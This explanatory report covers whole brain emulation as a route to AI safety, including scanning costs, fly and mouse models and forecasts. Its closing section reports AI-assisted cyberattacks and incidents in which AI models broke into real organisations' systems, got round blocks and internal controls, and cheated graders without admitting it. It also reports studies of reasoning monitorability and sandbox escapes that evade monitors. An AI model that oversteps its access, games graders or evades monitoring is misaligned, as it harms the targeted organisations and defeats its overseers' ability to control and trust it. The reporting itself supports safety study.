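Dalrymple also thought there was about a 30% chance that glia, the brain's supporting cells, would be a blocker. At the 2023 workshop, the neuroscientist Renaud Jolivet complained that other speakers had ignored these cells, which he said make up 80% of the cells in the cortex. Glia influence how signals pass between neurons, but few people study them and hardly any models exist of what they compute. A group at the workshop proposed building a model of the brain that includes glia and, according to Foresight Institute, expected a complete version to take 50 years.

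Dalrymple replied that the scan would include the glia anyway, and that whatever they compute probably also depends on membrane proteins. If the two problems were independent, his figures would give a 21% chance that neither blocks the plan. If they usually occur together, as his reply implies, the chance is closer to 30%.

Several readers objected that the speed argument covers only reactions that take a fraction of a second, while much of what makes a researcher useful happens over hours or weeks, as the brain's connections change. Dalrymple agreed that his emulations would probably be unable to learn or form memories, and said he had often pointed this out. Such "frozen" emulations would be like the patient known as H.M., who could not form new memories after brain surgery.

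Byrnes thought this made them nearly useless for AI safety. A frozen emulation could give quick answers using what the person already knew, but GPT-4, then a leading language model, could do that too. He thought a frozen copy of the physicist Edward Witten would know far more string theory than GPT-4 but could not develop a series of new ideas into a groundbreaking paper. Another participant suggested scanning a student about to enter the International Mathematical Olympiad, and guessed that the frozen copy would still do well. Byrnes thought it might, because the student had done most of the learning beforehand. AI has since gone far beyond olympiad mathematics, so such a copy would now add little.

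Dalrymple thought frozen emulations might still be enough if people can split hard problems into small pieces and solve each piece without remembering the others. He was very uncertain whether this is possible. If it isn't, the thousands of years of thinking time that Salamon hoped to gain would go to researchers who could not remember what they had worked on.

### Byrnes's eight examples

The day after the discussion appeared, Byrnes published *8 examples informing my pessimism on uploading without reverse engineering* (2023). He agreed with Dalrymple that the first step should be a human connectome. But he objected to the idea that researchers could then measure what each kind of neuron does, connect the resulting models and get a working mind without understanding what the parts are for.

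One of his examples is the neurons that make a nursing mother release milk. Every few minutes they fire together and send a pulse of the hormone oxytocin into the blood. Researchers spent decades trying to reproduce these pulses from the properties of single neurons and succeeded only in 2008, even though the neurons are unusually easy to reach and they knew what the model had to do. For most of the brain, nobody knows what behaviour a correct model should produce.

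Another example counts directly against the speed argument. Animals learn to avoid a food if they feel sick a few hours after eating it, but not if they feel sick within a few minutes or after a few days. A new taste seems to start two chemical processes inside certain neurons, one wearing off after about three hours and the other after about eight. An experimenter who assumes that these neurons' behaviour depends only on the last few seconds would find it baffling. Byrnes suspected that something similar helps people return to an idea they had a few hours earlier, which an emulated scientist would need to do.

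He also questioned whether copying components is simpler than understanding functions. The brain has many strange components, such as a junction of three neurons in which one works backwards, so there may be as many kinds of component to describe as functions to understand. He put the number of functions at a few thousand at most, because humans have only about 20,000 genes that code for proteins, and those genes also build the rest of the body.

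Dalrymple's organoids partly address this, because researchers could use them to check early on whether a model predicts real activity. But as the organiser of the discussion pointed out, an organoid doesn't do anything, so nobody can check whether its emulation remembers what it learned. With a worm, researchers could at least test whether the copy still knows where to look for food. When the organiser asked Dalrymple how he would spend a first $1 billion, his list included finishing the worm emulation.

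Sandberg had a related worry that a team could spend years adjusting a bad model's parameters until it fitted the data. If an emulation misbehaves, the fault may lie in the simulation, the scan or the original experiment, or the model may lack something nobody has thought of.

Byrnes wished Dalrymple were right, because an emulation that nobody understands would be hard to modify, so people could run many copies of a kind and clever person without also learning how to build something more dangerous. But he expected emulation to require the kind of understanding that also leads to brain-like AI, and he guessed that emulations would then arrive at most a couple of years before it. Even a plan that finished before dangerous AI arrived might therefore gain very little time for safety work.

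### Competing with AI on cost

At the workshop, Cannell (2023) argued in *The Economic Parity Challenge* that if people want emulations as workers, the total cost of scanning and running them must be no higher than the cost of AGI that does the same work. Otherwise nobody would build emulations on a large scale, even if the science succeeded. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* later concluded that emulations would probably never compete with purpose-built AI.

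A government or philanthropist who wanted a small team of trusted safety researchers could ignore this test. Cannell himself allowed that expensive uploads might be worth paying for if they made later AGI behave better. But commercial demand usually funds machines in the hundreds of thousands, and without it people who fear AI would have to pay the whole cost of Dalrymple's plan.

### Lo-fi emulation

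At the 2023 workshop, a group that wanted to avoid most of the neuroscience proposed a "Lo-Fi Mouse" for about $10 million. They would fill a mouse's cage with cameras and other sensors, record its whole life and train a neural network to make a simulated mouse behave the same way. They would then scan the real mouse's brain for comparison. One member explained in a comment on Byrnes's post that any system's behaviour carries indirect information about what is going on inside it, so a network that learns to reproduce enough of the behaviour may recover some of the structure too. A second network could later learn to predict the first one's settings from a brain scan.

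By the next workshop, in Berkeley in May 2024, this had become one of the main approaches. *Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (Rao, 2024) distinguishes lo-fi methods, which build a model of a whole brain from partial data, from hi-fi methods, which try to reproduce nearly all the biology. Catalin Mitelut planned to record freely moving rats or mice and train the kind of network used in language models to predict both their brain activity and their behaviour. Aurelia Song of Nectome proposed combining brain-imaging data from living people with connectomes. Patrick Mineault thought there might soon be enough recordings to train on, because a million hours would be roughly comparable to a trillion of the word fragments that language models learn from.

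Participants estimated that a lo-fi mouse emulation would cost at least $20 million, a macaque $100 million and a human $1–2 billion. They put a hi-fi human emulation at $2–4 billion, close to Dalrymple's X-ray estimate and far below his $120 billion estimate. Rao describes these as ballpark figures on which the participants did not fully agree. The Foresight Institute announced a $1 million prize for a lo-fi mouse emulation.

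A lo-fi copy is a simulation in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense, but not necessarily an emulation. This weakens the main safety argument for emulation, which is that a copy with the same internal causes as a trustworthy person should remain trustworthy in new situations. In the LessWrong discussion, Thiergart worried that a network trained on brain activity might look human but behave unpredictably in an unfamiliar situation. Dalrymple thought such training was only a little better than training on words. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* raises the same objection to using machine learning to fill gaps in a more detailed emulation. The hi-fi group in Berkeley also considered its approach safer.

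Lo-fi research could still be useful for studying the brain. Mineault was mainly interested in virtual experiments, in which researchers can see every part of the model, switch parts off and repeat the test without using more animals. But lo-fi methods were cheaper than hi-fi ones partly because they lacked the property that had made emulation attractive to people worried about AI.

### Emulation as a hedge

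All these plans depended on winning a race against AI. In *A reason to hedge on whole-brain emulation for AGI* (2024), Randal Koene of Carboncopies argued for emulation in case the race stopped. He took his premise from Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness*, published the same month.

Aschenbrenner argued that AI was improving so fast because of changes that can happen only once. Developers were raising their spending from millions of dollars towards $100 billion or even $1 trillion for a single computing cluster, and they could not go much higher. Chip makers were specialising their products for AI, and much of the world's scientific talent was moving into the field. He expected the effective computing power behind AI to grow about 100,000-fold in four years and more slowly after the early 2030s. He concluded that AGI would probably arrive within the decade or take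 much longer.

Koene thought people had paid too little attention to the second possibility. If a trillion-dollar cluster does not produce AGI, building a larger one may cost more than hiring human researchers. Progress would then depend on new ideas, some of which might have to come from studying the brain. He wanted to study whole brains because he thought human intelligence comes from several learning methods working together, which researchers could miss if they study one region at a time.

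This is a sensible hedge for someone who wants AGI. AI progress has not stalled so far, and for someone who fears AGI, a stall would have mixed effects. It would give emulation researchers the decades they need, and those who had started early would be well ahead. But on Koene's own account, their discoveries would also help AI developers resume progress. The hedge would reduce risk only if emulation researchers could finish before others used their results, which is harder if those results are exactly what AI developers need.

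### Did any plan fit into ten years?

| Plan | Time | What the time covers |
|---|---|---|
| McIntyre, 2023 | 5 years | A complete human upload |
| Dalrymple, 2023 | 10 years | Imaging one human brain |
| Hi-fi human, 2024 | About 15 years | 10 years of research, then 5 to build the first emulation |
| Lo-fi human, 2024 | 7 years, or up to 20 | Recording people and training a model on the data |

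Dalrymple's title refers to ten-year forecasts for AI, but his calculation allots all ten years to imaging. All 600,000 microscopes would have to start on the first day, before anyone had solved the labelling problem or built the factories. The organiser of the discussion quoted 15 years and about $500 billion for the whole plan, which would mean finishing in about 2038. That fits the claim that the plan might work before 2040, but it is five years too late if dangerous AI arrives in 2033.

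More money could shorten the imaging. If preparation took five years, 1.2 million microscopes could scan the brain in the remaining five for $240 billion, or 600 beamlines could do it for $6 billion. Shortening the preparation with money is much harder, because researchers have to try a method, see how it fails and try again. AI might help with this, and Dalrymple expected it to speed up image analysis first and modelling next. He thought it would be slowest to help with manufacturing and repairing the microscopes, the most expensive part of his plan.

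The seven-year estimate for a lo-fi human fits the timeline, but the working group on lo-fi methods said that a comprehensive human model could take up to 20 years, and the result might not be an emulation. The remaining estimate, McIntyre's five years, depends on a very cheap scan and on transformers learning how brains work with little help from neuroscience.

By November 2023 Dalrymple was no longer pursuing uploading, partly because he did not think it would save the world, even if the emulations could learn.

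## Fly brains, mouse brains and the forecast for a human emulation, 2024 to 2026

Dalrymple had wanted someone to finish emulating the worm before attempting a human. Instead, the next serious test of whether researchers can turn a wiring diagram into a working brain used the fruit fly. In 2024, after five years of work, the FlyWire project published a connectome of one adult female fly's brain, with about 140,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Flies learn, remember and court each other with songs, so a faithful model would have to reproduce far more than crawling.

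### A fly brain in a virtual body

Philip Shiu and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, built a running model from the map the same year. Each digital neuron adds up the signals it receives, slowly loses its built-up charge, and fires when the total passes a threshold. The neurons differ in their connections and in whether they excite or inhibit their neighbours, which the team inferred from the chemical each neuron probably releases.

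Schons describes the main test, in which the researchers fed a simulated taste of sugar into the model's taste neurons and let the activity spread. The resulting pattern was reasonably close to recordings from real flies, and the model also reproduced the circuit for grooming. The researchers silenced most of the virtual brain to stop other activity from interfering with the feeding response.

The fly result counts in favour of scanning, and nobody has got this far with the worm. The fly's wiring, plus a guess about which connections excite and which inhibit, was enough to reproduce part of two behaviours, feeding and grooming. But both are innate reactions to a taste or a touch, which are probably the easiest kind for a wiring diagram to explain. The model also leaves out hunger, which changes how a fly reacts to the same sugar.

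The model also had no body until March 2026, when the start-up Eon Systems showed a video of a virtual fly following a taste trail, stopping to clean dust off itself, walking on to a slice of banana and eating. According to Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), the company joined the Berkeley model to a published virtual body with 87 joints. Brain and body exchange information every 15 milliseconds:

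1. Contact with virtual sugar or dust activates the matching sensory neurons.
2. The brain model works out how the activity spreads.
3. Software reads a few of the neurons that carry commands from the brain to the body. Two of them control turning, another controls forward speed, and others control grooming and feeding.
4. Separate controllers convert the commands into movements, which change what the fly senses next.

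Much of what makes the video lifelike happens in the last step. The controllers had already learned to walk by imitating real flies, so the brain model steers while the controllers move the legs. Eon compares this to predicting what a car will do from its steering wheel and pedals without simulating the engine. A real fly has more than 1,000 command neurons, many of which work in groups. Eon's team used a small selection of them and chose by hand how strongly they affect the body. The simulated fly also has a model of vision, but what it sees hardly influences what it does. In the brain model, an approaching object activates the neurons for escape, but the body cannot yet flee.

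The publicity went further than this. Nemitz (2026), in *Startup Eon Systems demonstrates first multi-behavioral brain emulation*, quoted a description of the fly as a real copy of a biological brain. Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload* says the Berkeley model predicted motor behaviour with 95% accuracy, but that figure can only cover the few reactions anyone had tested. Eon's own, much more careful account calls the fly a demonstration and research platform and warns against treating it as proof that structure alone can produce everything a fly does. In *Trym Braathen's Quick takes* on the Effective Altruism Forum, Braathen had wondered whether the virtual fly could feel pain but, after reading Eon's account, doubted that it was a whole-brain emulation at all.

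The minimum requirements that Zanichelli and colleagues set for an emulation support this doubt.

| Requirement | Eon's fly |
|---|---|
| Verified wiring diagram | Yes, for the brain |
| Realistic variety of cells | Partly: the wiring is realistic, but the neurons follow one simple type of equation |
| Connections that grow and disappear | Largely missing |
| Neurons with internal parts | No |
| Interacting chemical signals | Largely missing |

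The fly model comes close to the survey's threshold for a "whole brain", which is 90% of the neurons. Eon gives a count of about 140,000 neurons, and The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* gives more than 125,000. A model can therefore include nearly every neuron in a brain and still lack most of what an emulation needs, according to the survey.

Biologists have since mapped some of the parts that Eon had to replace with trained software. Zanichelli and colleagues list a 2025 connectome of a male fly that covers both the brain and the nerve cord, the insect's equivalent of a spinal cord. Another map, published in *Nature* in June 2026, traces how the fly's nervous system interacts with the rest of its body. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new 'embodied' connectome reveals* reports that the map challenges the idea of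 centralised control, because local circuits spread through the system seem to coordinate behaviour together. If so, a model that reads a few commands from the brain is missing part of the control system. A much stronger test would be to replace the trained walking software with the mapped nerve cord and see whether the fly can still walk.

### Large simulations with guessed wiring

Computers can already run networks far larger than a fly's brain. In 2025 the Allen Institute and Japanese partners used the supercomputer Fugaku to simulate an entire mouse cortex, with about nine million neurons and 26 billion connections. The simulated neurons had internal parts, unlike those in the fly simulation. But nobody has mapped a whole mouse cortex, so the team inferred the wiring from partial data.

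The largest simulation, run at Fudan University in 2024, had 86 billion simple neurons. It ran at 1/120 of real speed, so simulating about five minutes of brain time took roughly ten hours. Its neurons had 600 connections each on average, a fifth to a tenth as many as real ones. Schons attributes the slowness mainly to the 14,000 processors spending much of their time waiting for messages from one another.

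He estimates that running a simple brain model takes only a gaming computer for a fly, about 20 graphics processors for a mouse and about 20,000 for a human. At $1 to $4 an hour per processor, the human model would cost $20,000 to $80,000 an hour, the same range as the estimate in *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* Running many copies of a first human emulation would therefore be expensive, but the hardware to run one, at least slowly, already exists.

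Hardware was the last requirement to be met in more than half of the successful runs of Sandberg's early forecasting model. Zanichelli and colleagues now see data as the main obstacle, because builders cannot set a model's millions or trillions of parameters without measurements. If data is the last requirement to be met, Sandberg's reasoning suggests that society may get less warning.

### Why a mouse connectome looks cheaper

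The estimated cost of scanning has changed the most. Schons writes that he found emulation absurd in 2023, when the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, estimated that mapping a mouse brain would require 20 electron microscopes running for about five years. The whole project could take 17 years. Nearly all the money would go to people correcting the software's mistakes. Checking one mouse neuron can take a person 40 hours or more, compared with 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron.

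In May 2025 Google Research released PATHFINDER, a program that traces neurons through the images. It learned from thousands of neurons that people had already checked, so it can recognise when joining two fragments would produce an implausible shape. Schons says it reduces human proofreading about 80-fold. Applied to the Wellcome estimate, that gives:

| | Wellcome estimate, 2023 | With 80 times less proofreading |
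|---|---|---|
| Imaging | $200–300 million | $200–300 million |
| Proofreading | $7–21 billion | $90–260 million |
| Total | $7.2–21.3 billion | $290–560 million |

PATHFINDER's reported speed is consistent with this. If one person using it can check 67,200 cubic microns of tissue an hour, a mouse brain of about 500 cubic millimetres would take 7.4 million hours, or five years of full-time work for about 740 people. Without the program it would take almost 600 million hours, which at $12 to $35 an hour would cost the $7–21 billion in the Wellcome estimate.

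Automated tracing alone therefore brings the price of a mouse connectome down to a few hundred million dollars. Schons gives $100 million and about five years in his introduction, but later in the essay he puts the first mouse connectome in the low hundreds of millions and subsequent ones in the tens of millions. The higher figure is easier to defend, because $100 million would mean mapping the mouse's 70 million neurons for about $1.40 each. Mapping small animals now costs about $100 a neuron, down from $16,500 for the first worm.

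Getting to $100 million would also require cheaper imaging, and Schons looks to expansion microscopy for that. Researchers can now enlarge tissue twentyfold in each direction, but this multiplies the volume by 8,000 and turns a mouse brain into about four litres of gel. At the microscope speed and price Dalrymple used in 2023, imaging that gel within five years would take about 2,500 microscopes and cost $500 million. Elevenfold expansion would reduce this to about 420 microscopes and $84 million, but the images would show less detail.

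Zanichelli and colleagues report that some microscopes have imaged entire mouse brains far faster than electron microscopes can, but at lower resolution, while other groups have reached the necessary resolution in small samples. Nobody has yet combined that speed and resolution across a whole mouse brain. Protein barcodes, the third advance behind the lower estimate, could help software match pieces of the same neuron across a gap in the images, which would further reduce proofreading. So far, researchers have only demonstrated the principle.

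The $100 million is a projection from methods that work separately on small pieces of tissue. The largest piece of mouse brain reconstructed in this detail is still the cubic millimetre mentioned earlier. It contains about 120,000 neurons, and people have proofread only a small fraction of them. A US National Institutes of Health project aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to build the infrastructure for a complete connectome by 2033.

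Schons estimates the cost of a human connectome by multiplying the mouse figures by 1,000. At current equipment prices, the first would cost about $100 billion and each later one tens of billions. The images would take up 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, or more than two billion one-terabyte drives. AI-based compression has shrunk such data by a factor of up to 128. At that ratio, the images would fit on about 20 million drives.

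### Recording living neurons

The best recordings of living neurons cover about 80% of a larval zebrafish's brain, but they usually last only minutes or hours and sample too slowly to detect single spikes. In mice, researchers can record about one million neurons, or 1 to 2% of the total.

Schons compares recording methods by how many measurements they make each second. Today's best method records one million neurons 20 times a second, or 20 million measurements. Recording every neuron 200 times a second would take 14 billion for a mouse, 700 times as many, and 17.2 trillion for a human, 860,000 times as many. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the measurement rate has grown about a hundredfold since 2008. If it kept growing at that pace, it would reach the level needed for a mouse around 2049 and for a human around 2075. Even these dates are optimistic, because the method relies on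 light, which cannot reach most of a large brain.

A mammal could therefore be emulated earlier only if researchers can do without the recordings. The survey proposes recording and mapping the same small animals completely, using the results to learn rules that predict a neuron's activity from its structure, and then applying those rules to larger brains that researchers have only scanned. Dalrymple's plan for organoids is similar, but a fish or a fly also has behaviour to check the model against.

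The first data of this kind are arriving. Researchers from Harvard, Google and the Janelia research campus recorded 70,000 neurons in a larval zebrafish during behavioural tasks, then scanned the same fish's brain with an electron microscope. The work took hundreds of attempts and cost more than $10 million. In 2025 they published a test of how well models predict the recorded activity, and they expected to finish the connectome in 2026. Carboncopies works on a related problem, using artificial brains whose wiring it knows in advance so that researchers can see exactly where a reconstruction method goes wrong.

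It is uncertain whether rules learned from a fish would work for a mouse. Schons calls inferring activity from structure speculative and surprisingly underexplored. The Berkeley fly is modest evidence that it can succeed, as is another fly model, which is built from the wiring of 64 types of visual cell, trained on the task those cells perform, and then used to predict activity across the circuits that detect motion. But mammals have larger neurons with more complex branches, and the relevant chemistry may differ. If hundreds of kinds of protein matter, as Schons thinks possible, a scan would have to measure them all before the rules could be applied.

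### Digital twins

Some researchers hope to avoid both slicing brains and implanting electrodes. On 2 November 2026 Stanford University announced one such project, which will collect about 14,000 hours of brain scans from roughly 100 people over five years and train an AI model on them, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). The venture capitalist Mark Stevens, his wife Mary Stevens and the philanthropist Clara Wu Tsai are funding it, and Stanford has not disclosed the amount. One aim is to speed up the detection and treatment of brain disorders (Chan, 2026, *University launches project to develop predictive models of the brain*).

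Volunteers will watch and listen to natural scenes, remember things and describe what they experienced. A powerful MRI scanner will locate changes in blood flow to within about a millimetre, and magnetic sensors worn on the head will time the activity to the millisecond. Wu Tsai Neurosciences Institute's *Stanford Digital Brain Project* (2026) proposes, more boldly, that a model required to match both kinds of scan and the volunteers' behaviour will reveal activity in finer detail than either scan can, rivalling electrodes inside the brain.

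There is good reason to doubt this, because a cubic millimetre of human cortex contains more than 10,000 neurons, and many different patterns of firing could produce the same change in blood flow. The magnetic signals and behavioural data rule out some of these patterns but probably leave a huge number. This is the same problem as with the worm's connection strengths, on a much larger scale. Zanichelli and colleagues say little about such scans in their survey because the scans lack the detail that emulation requires. The Transmitter also reports open questions about whether the project is feasible and scientifically useful.

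There may also be too little data. Mineault had suggested that a million hours of recordings would be roughly comparable to a trillion word fragments. By that measure, 14,000 hours would be comparable to 14 billion fragments, a small amount for a modern language model, though 140 hours from each volunteer is a lot for brain imaging.

This kind of model has already worked on part of a mouse's brain. Bai (2025), in *AI models of the brain could serve as 'digital twins' in research*, describes one that predicts how neurons in the visual cortex respond to images, but it learned from finer recordings, made inside the brain.

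The term "digital twin" makes these projects sound closer to emulation than they are. A review led by Ruohan Zhang of the University of Warwick, described in The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem*, reserves the term for a model of one particular person that researchers keep updating with new measurements, so a model trained on 100 people's scans would not qualify. Meta's *Introducing TRIBE v2* (2026) uses the term for a model that predicts how brains respond to films and speech. A study of 6,986 people, described in The Brighter Side of News' *Digital brain twins link aging and dementia with environmental conditions*, comes closer to Zhang's meaning because each person has their own model. But each model divides the brain into only 90 regions, and the personal models fitted the scans just 12% better than group averages did.

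If Stanford's project succeeds, it will produce a simulation in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense. It could still provide a test for later emulations, because a good human emulation should produce the same scans as real people doing the same tasks.

### Schons's forecast

Schons based his dates on about 3,500 hours of research with his colleagues and discussions with more than 50 researchers. He calls the dates optimistic and attaches no probabilities to them. They depend on first building a convincing emulation of a brain with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fly's or a young fish's. He thinks that could happen within three to eight years for about $100 million. *Press & Media*, from MxSchons GmbH, the company that coordinated the 2025 survey, gives a similar price and a timeline of "potentially within the decade".

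| Emulation | Date | With his error bars | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fly or young fish | 2029–2034 | None given | About $100 million |
| Mouse | 2030s | Up to the late 2040s | $1 billion, possibly $10 billion |
| Human | Late 2040s | Late 2060s to late 2090s | Tens of billions, possibly hundreds of billions |

The error bars only make the dates later. Ten extra years would put the mouse emulation in the 2040s, and 20 to 50 extra years would put the human emulation between about 2068 and 2098. The delays would also add up, because researchers have to learn enough from each animal to attempt the next. If the mouse emulation arrives in 2049, a human emulation by the late 2040s is impossible. The median in Sandberg's 2014 forecast was 2064, which falls between the late 2040s and about 2068, so Schons's forecast is not clearly earlier or later than Sandberg's.

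The price also depends on microscopes, storage and computing becoming several times cheaper by the 2040s. At today's equipment prices, Schons expects the first human connectome alone to cost about $100 billion, more than his "tens of billions" for the whole emulation. Such a drop seems plausible given how fast costs have fallen, but someone has to keep funding the work in the meantime, and Zanichelli and colleagues count at most 5,000 people in the world in emulation and its neighbouring fields combined.

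Schons forecasts a generic human emulation in the late 2040s. He expects builders to pool data from many brains because no single brain will provide enough. If they pool only the rules by which neurons behave, the model could keep one donor's wiring. If they also average the wiring, they will probably lose whatever any one person had learned, and the emulation might have to learn a language before anyone could talk to it. He treats copying a particular person, with their memories and personality, as a further and more speculative step, and gives no date for it.

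His definition of emulation includes connections that change with experience, so he isn't forecasting a frozen emulation. A frozen one might come sooner, since builders could leave out the slow rules of learning. But plans to use emulations for AI safety usually need a trusted person who can also learn, and an emulation of that kind would come later than anything in the table.

### How much AI could shorten the wait

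Schons expects AI to speed up some steps enormously but doubts that this will bring the final date much closer. Emulation requires dozens of steps in sequence, and many involve tissue. Chemicals take time to spread through a brain, and animals take time to grow. The work also depends on expensive machines, permission to use human brains, and skills that take years to learn in a laboratory. New discoveries can add work as well as remove it.

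The following sum shows what his argument depends on. Let T be the number of years the work would take at the present pace, d the share that happens on computers, and s and p the factors by which AI speeds up the computer work and the laboratory work:

$$T_{\text{new}} = \frac{d\,T}{s} + \frac{(1-d)\,T}{p}$$

Suppose a human emulation is 22 years away, in line with his forecast of the late 2040s, and half of that time is computer work. If AI makes the computer work ten times faster but doesn't speed up the laboratory work, the wait falls to about 12 years. Making the computer work a hundred times faster saves only one more year. But if AI also doubles the speed of the laboratory work, the wait falls to less than seven years. These numbers are invented, and real projects overlap their steps, but the wait depends mostly on how much AI can speed up experiments.

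So far, the clearest gains have come from software. PATHFINDER removed most of the cost of proofreading, which had looked prohibitive only two years earlier, and helped change Schons's mind about whether emulation was possible. Forecasters could easily underestimate the next such gain. For instance, AI might learn to predict neural activity from scans with far fewer experiments, which would also save laboratory time. But proofreading was unusually easy to automate because people had already produced thousands of correct examples for the software to learn from, while there are no examples of a correctly emulated brain.

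Researchers who use AI to model the brain report a similar limit. In IBM's *The brain in the machine*, Takuya Ito of IBM Research says that AI can generate hypotheses faster but scientists still have to test them, and that the cost and difficulty of collecting brain data are a central constraint. Robots that ran experiments day and night would ease that constraint. A much larger budget would too, since many laboratories can grow, record and scan animals at the same time. Without such help, the first generic human emulation would still be due in the late 2030s, even with a large speed-up in software.

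## How dangerous AI has become, and what is expected within ten years, 2023 to 2026

If a human emulation is due in the late 2040s at the earliest, or the late 2030s with a lot of help from AI, then AI has more than ten years to become dangerous first. A decade ago, the main evidence on whether it would came from a few surveys. By December 2026 there were also real attacks, accidents inside AI companies and measurements of how fast AI was improving. Some of this evidence bears on the question more than the rest. Cheaper break-ins are a problem even if AI never gets much better, while the case for catastrophe within ten years depends on how well developers control their systems and how much more capable they become.

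### The attacks of autumn 2026

In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a significant rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents, programs that carry out long series of steps on their own. Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* says the attackers ran software that security teams use to test their own defences on cheap open models, or on commercial models obtained through illegal resellers. They put some services out of action and broke into some organisations' systems.

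The FBI gave a similar warning about one of these testing tools. Habertürk's *FBI'dan siber saldırı uyarısı* reports that the tool can take an intruder from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours, and that hackers have used it since at least August against targets including banks, governments, energy companies and health services. One attack, on a South Korean financial institution, exposed the personal data of about 67,000 people. On 5 December the FBI warned the public again after a series of intrusions. Hindustan Times' *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets* reports that these reached an unclassified CIA system and an FBI database of warrants. US officials suspect hackers affiliated with China, which denies it.

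So far attackers have become faster without needing new methods. UA.News' *UK cyber centre reports sharp rise in AI-driven attacks* describes the NCSC's finding that they were exploiting old weaknesses, such as easily guessed passwords, that might once have gone unnoticed for years but that software can now find in minutes. In the agency's annual report, 88% of incidents at large organisations began through four familiar routes, including phishing and the misuse of valid accounts, according to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*. The NCSC believes that AI revealed these weaknesses but did not create them, as quoted in techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*.

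That is reassuring about AI, but its victims have had years to fix these problems and mostly haven't. The NCSC expects AI-powered attacks on critical British infrastructure by 2028, again mainly through existing methods on a larger scale. The distinction between faster attacks and new kinds of attack may not last. Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks* also reports that AI had just helped to find two critical flaws in a programming language that 70% of websites depend on. Defenders were able to start repairs, but the discovery shows that AI can help find new weaknesses.

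Even so, a society can recover from attacks like these. Biological misuse could be far worse because a pathogen spreads by itself, but the evidence for this risk is weaker. In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests new models, reported that AI far surpassed PhD-level experts in some aspects of chemistry and biology. MLex's *AI capabilities improving fast, models still vulnerable, UK testing agency says* (2025) reports that AISI's testers could still get round the safeguards of every model they tried. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, notes that several developers added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their models would help a novice make a biological weapon. This does not show that the models would provide such help. A person with excellent instructions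 still needs materials and laboratory skill, which test questions do not measure.

### Models that overstepped their limits

Those attacks were deliberate, but in other cases in 2026, developers found that their own systems had attacked real organisations without anyone intending it.

Anthropic tests its Claude models with exercises in which the model has to break into a fictional company's computer. In July, after searching 141,006 test runs, Anthropic disclosed that models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. The models had been told they had no internet access, but a faulty set-up had left them connected. The company later found a fourth incident, and a search of about 481 million transcripts revealed nothing else as serious.

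Anthropic first described these incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had repeatedly written that the internet around them was simulated. In September it withdrew that account. Its researchers now thought the models had tended to dismiss or misread evidence that their surroundings were real, and had recklessly kept working on the task. In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed. When the researchers re-ran that case with clearer signs that the target was real, the model admitted more readily that it might do harm, but stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

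Writing after the first disclosure, Ross McKerchar of the security firm Sophos was less alarmed. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, he treats such incidents as failures of containment, which ordinary security practices can already prevent. He is right that properly isolating the tests would have prevented all four incidents, and Anthropic agrees. But isolation works much better for tests than for products, because customers want agents that can use the internet.

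Anthropic also found that the models did not hide what they had done, work with other agents or pursue goals beyond the exercise. In a simulated version of the worst case, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, against roughly 30% for two newer models. That is an improvement, but 30% is still unacceptably high, and the company is unsure how well simulations predict behaviour outside them.

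OpenAI's cases are more varied. In July it disclosed that agents in training had got round internal controls and acted together to break into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. By mid-October its public list had grown to 19 cases, most of them from May or June. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) notes that the company rated two of the newest critical but took months to discover or disclose them. In one of the two, described in Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI*, a government website blocked a model's request, and the model kept trying until it got round the controls and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds. Another AI system, which was grading the work, marked some answers right and others wrong but did not consistently flag how the model had got them.

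Bengio has suggested that when a grader misses successful cheating, training rewards it, which makes the model more likely to cheat again. This is a hypothesis about one company's training, but milder cheating is widespread. Every model AISI had tested for cheating attempted it, and the models did not reliably admit it when asked.

These incidents cannot be used to calculate how often AI models misbehave. OpenAI warned that its cases are individual instances and do not show how often its models do so, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is a small proportion, but very few of those transcripts can have given a model both a reason to attack something and a way to reach it. OpenAI believes the industry has not solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed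 for much longer, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026). Some people suspect AI companies of exaggerating danger to make their products sound powerful, but that seems an unlikely motive for disclosing their own security failures.

### Whether people could catch the next failure

Developers usually monitor an agent with a second AI model, which reads the agent's actions and the reasoning it writes as it works. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) tracked the conditions that make this monitoring possible and found that many were weakening, some faster than the researchers had anticipated.

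Monitoring a model's reasoning depends partly on the model having to write it down to solve hard problems, because a monitor can't read steps the model never wrote. AISI measured this with mathematics problems rated by how long a strong competition student would need. Without written working, earlier models could solve problems that would take the student about six minutes. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve problems that would take about 40 minutes, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study.

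In another test, AISI told models to escape from a simulated sandbox, an environment that limits what a program can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% figure overstates the danger because it excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try. It escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs (0.45 × 0.36). The test also used a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions. However, the 45% figure would still matter to someone who stole the model or removed its safeguards.

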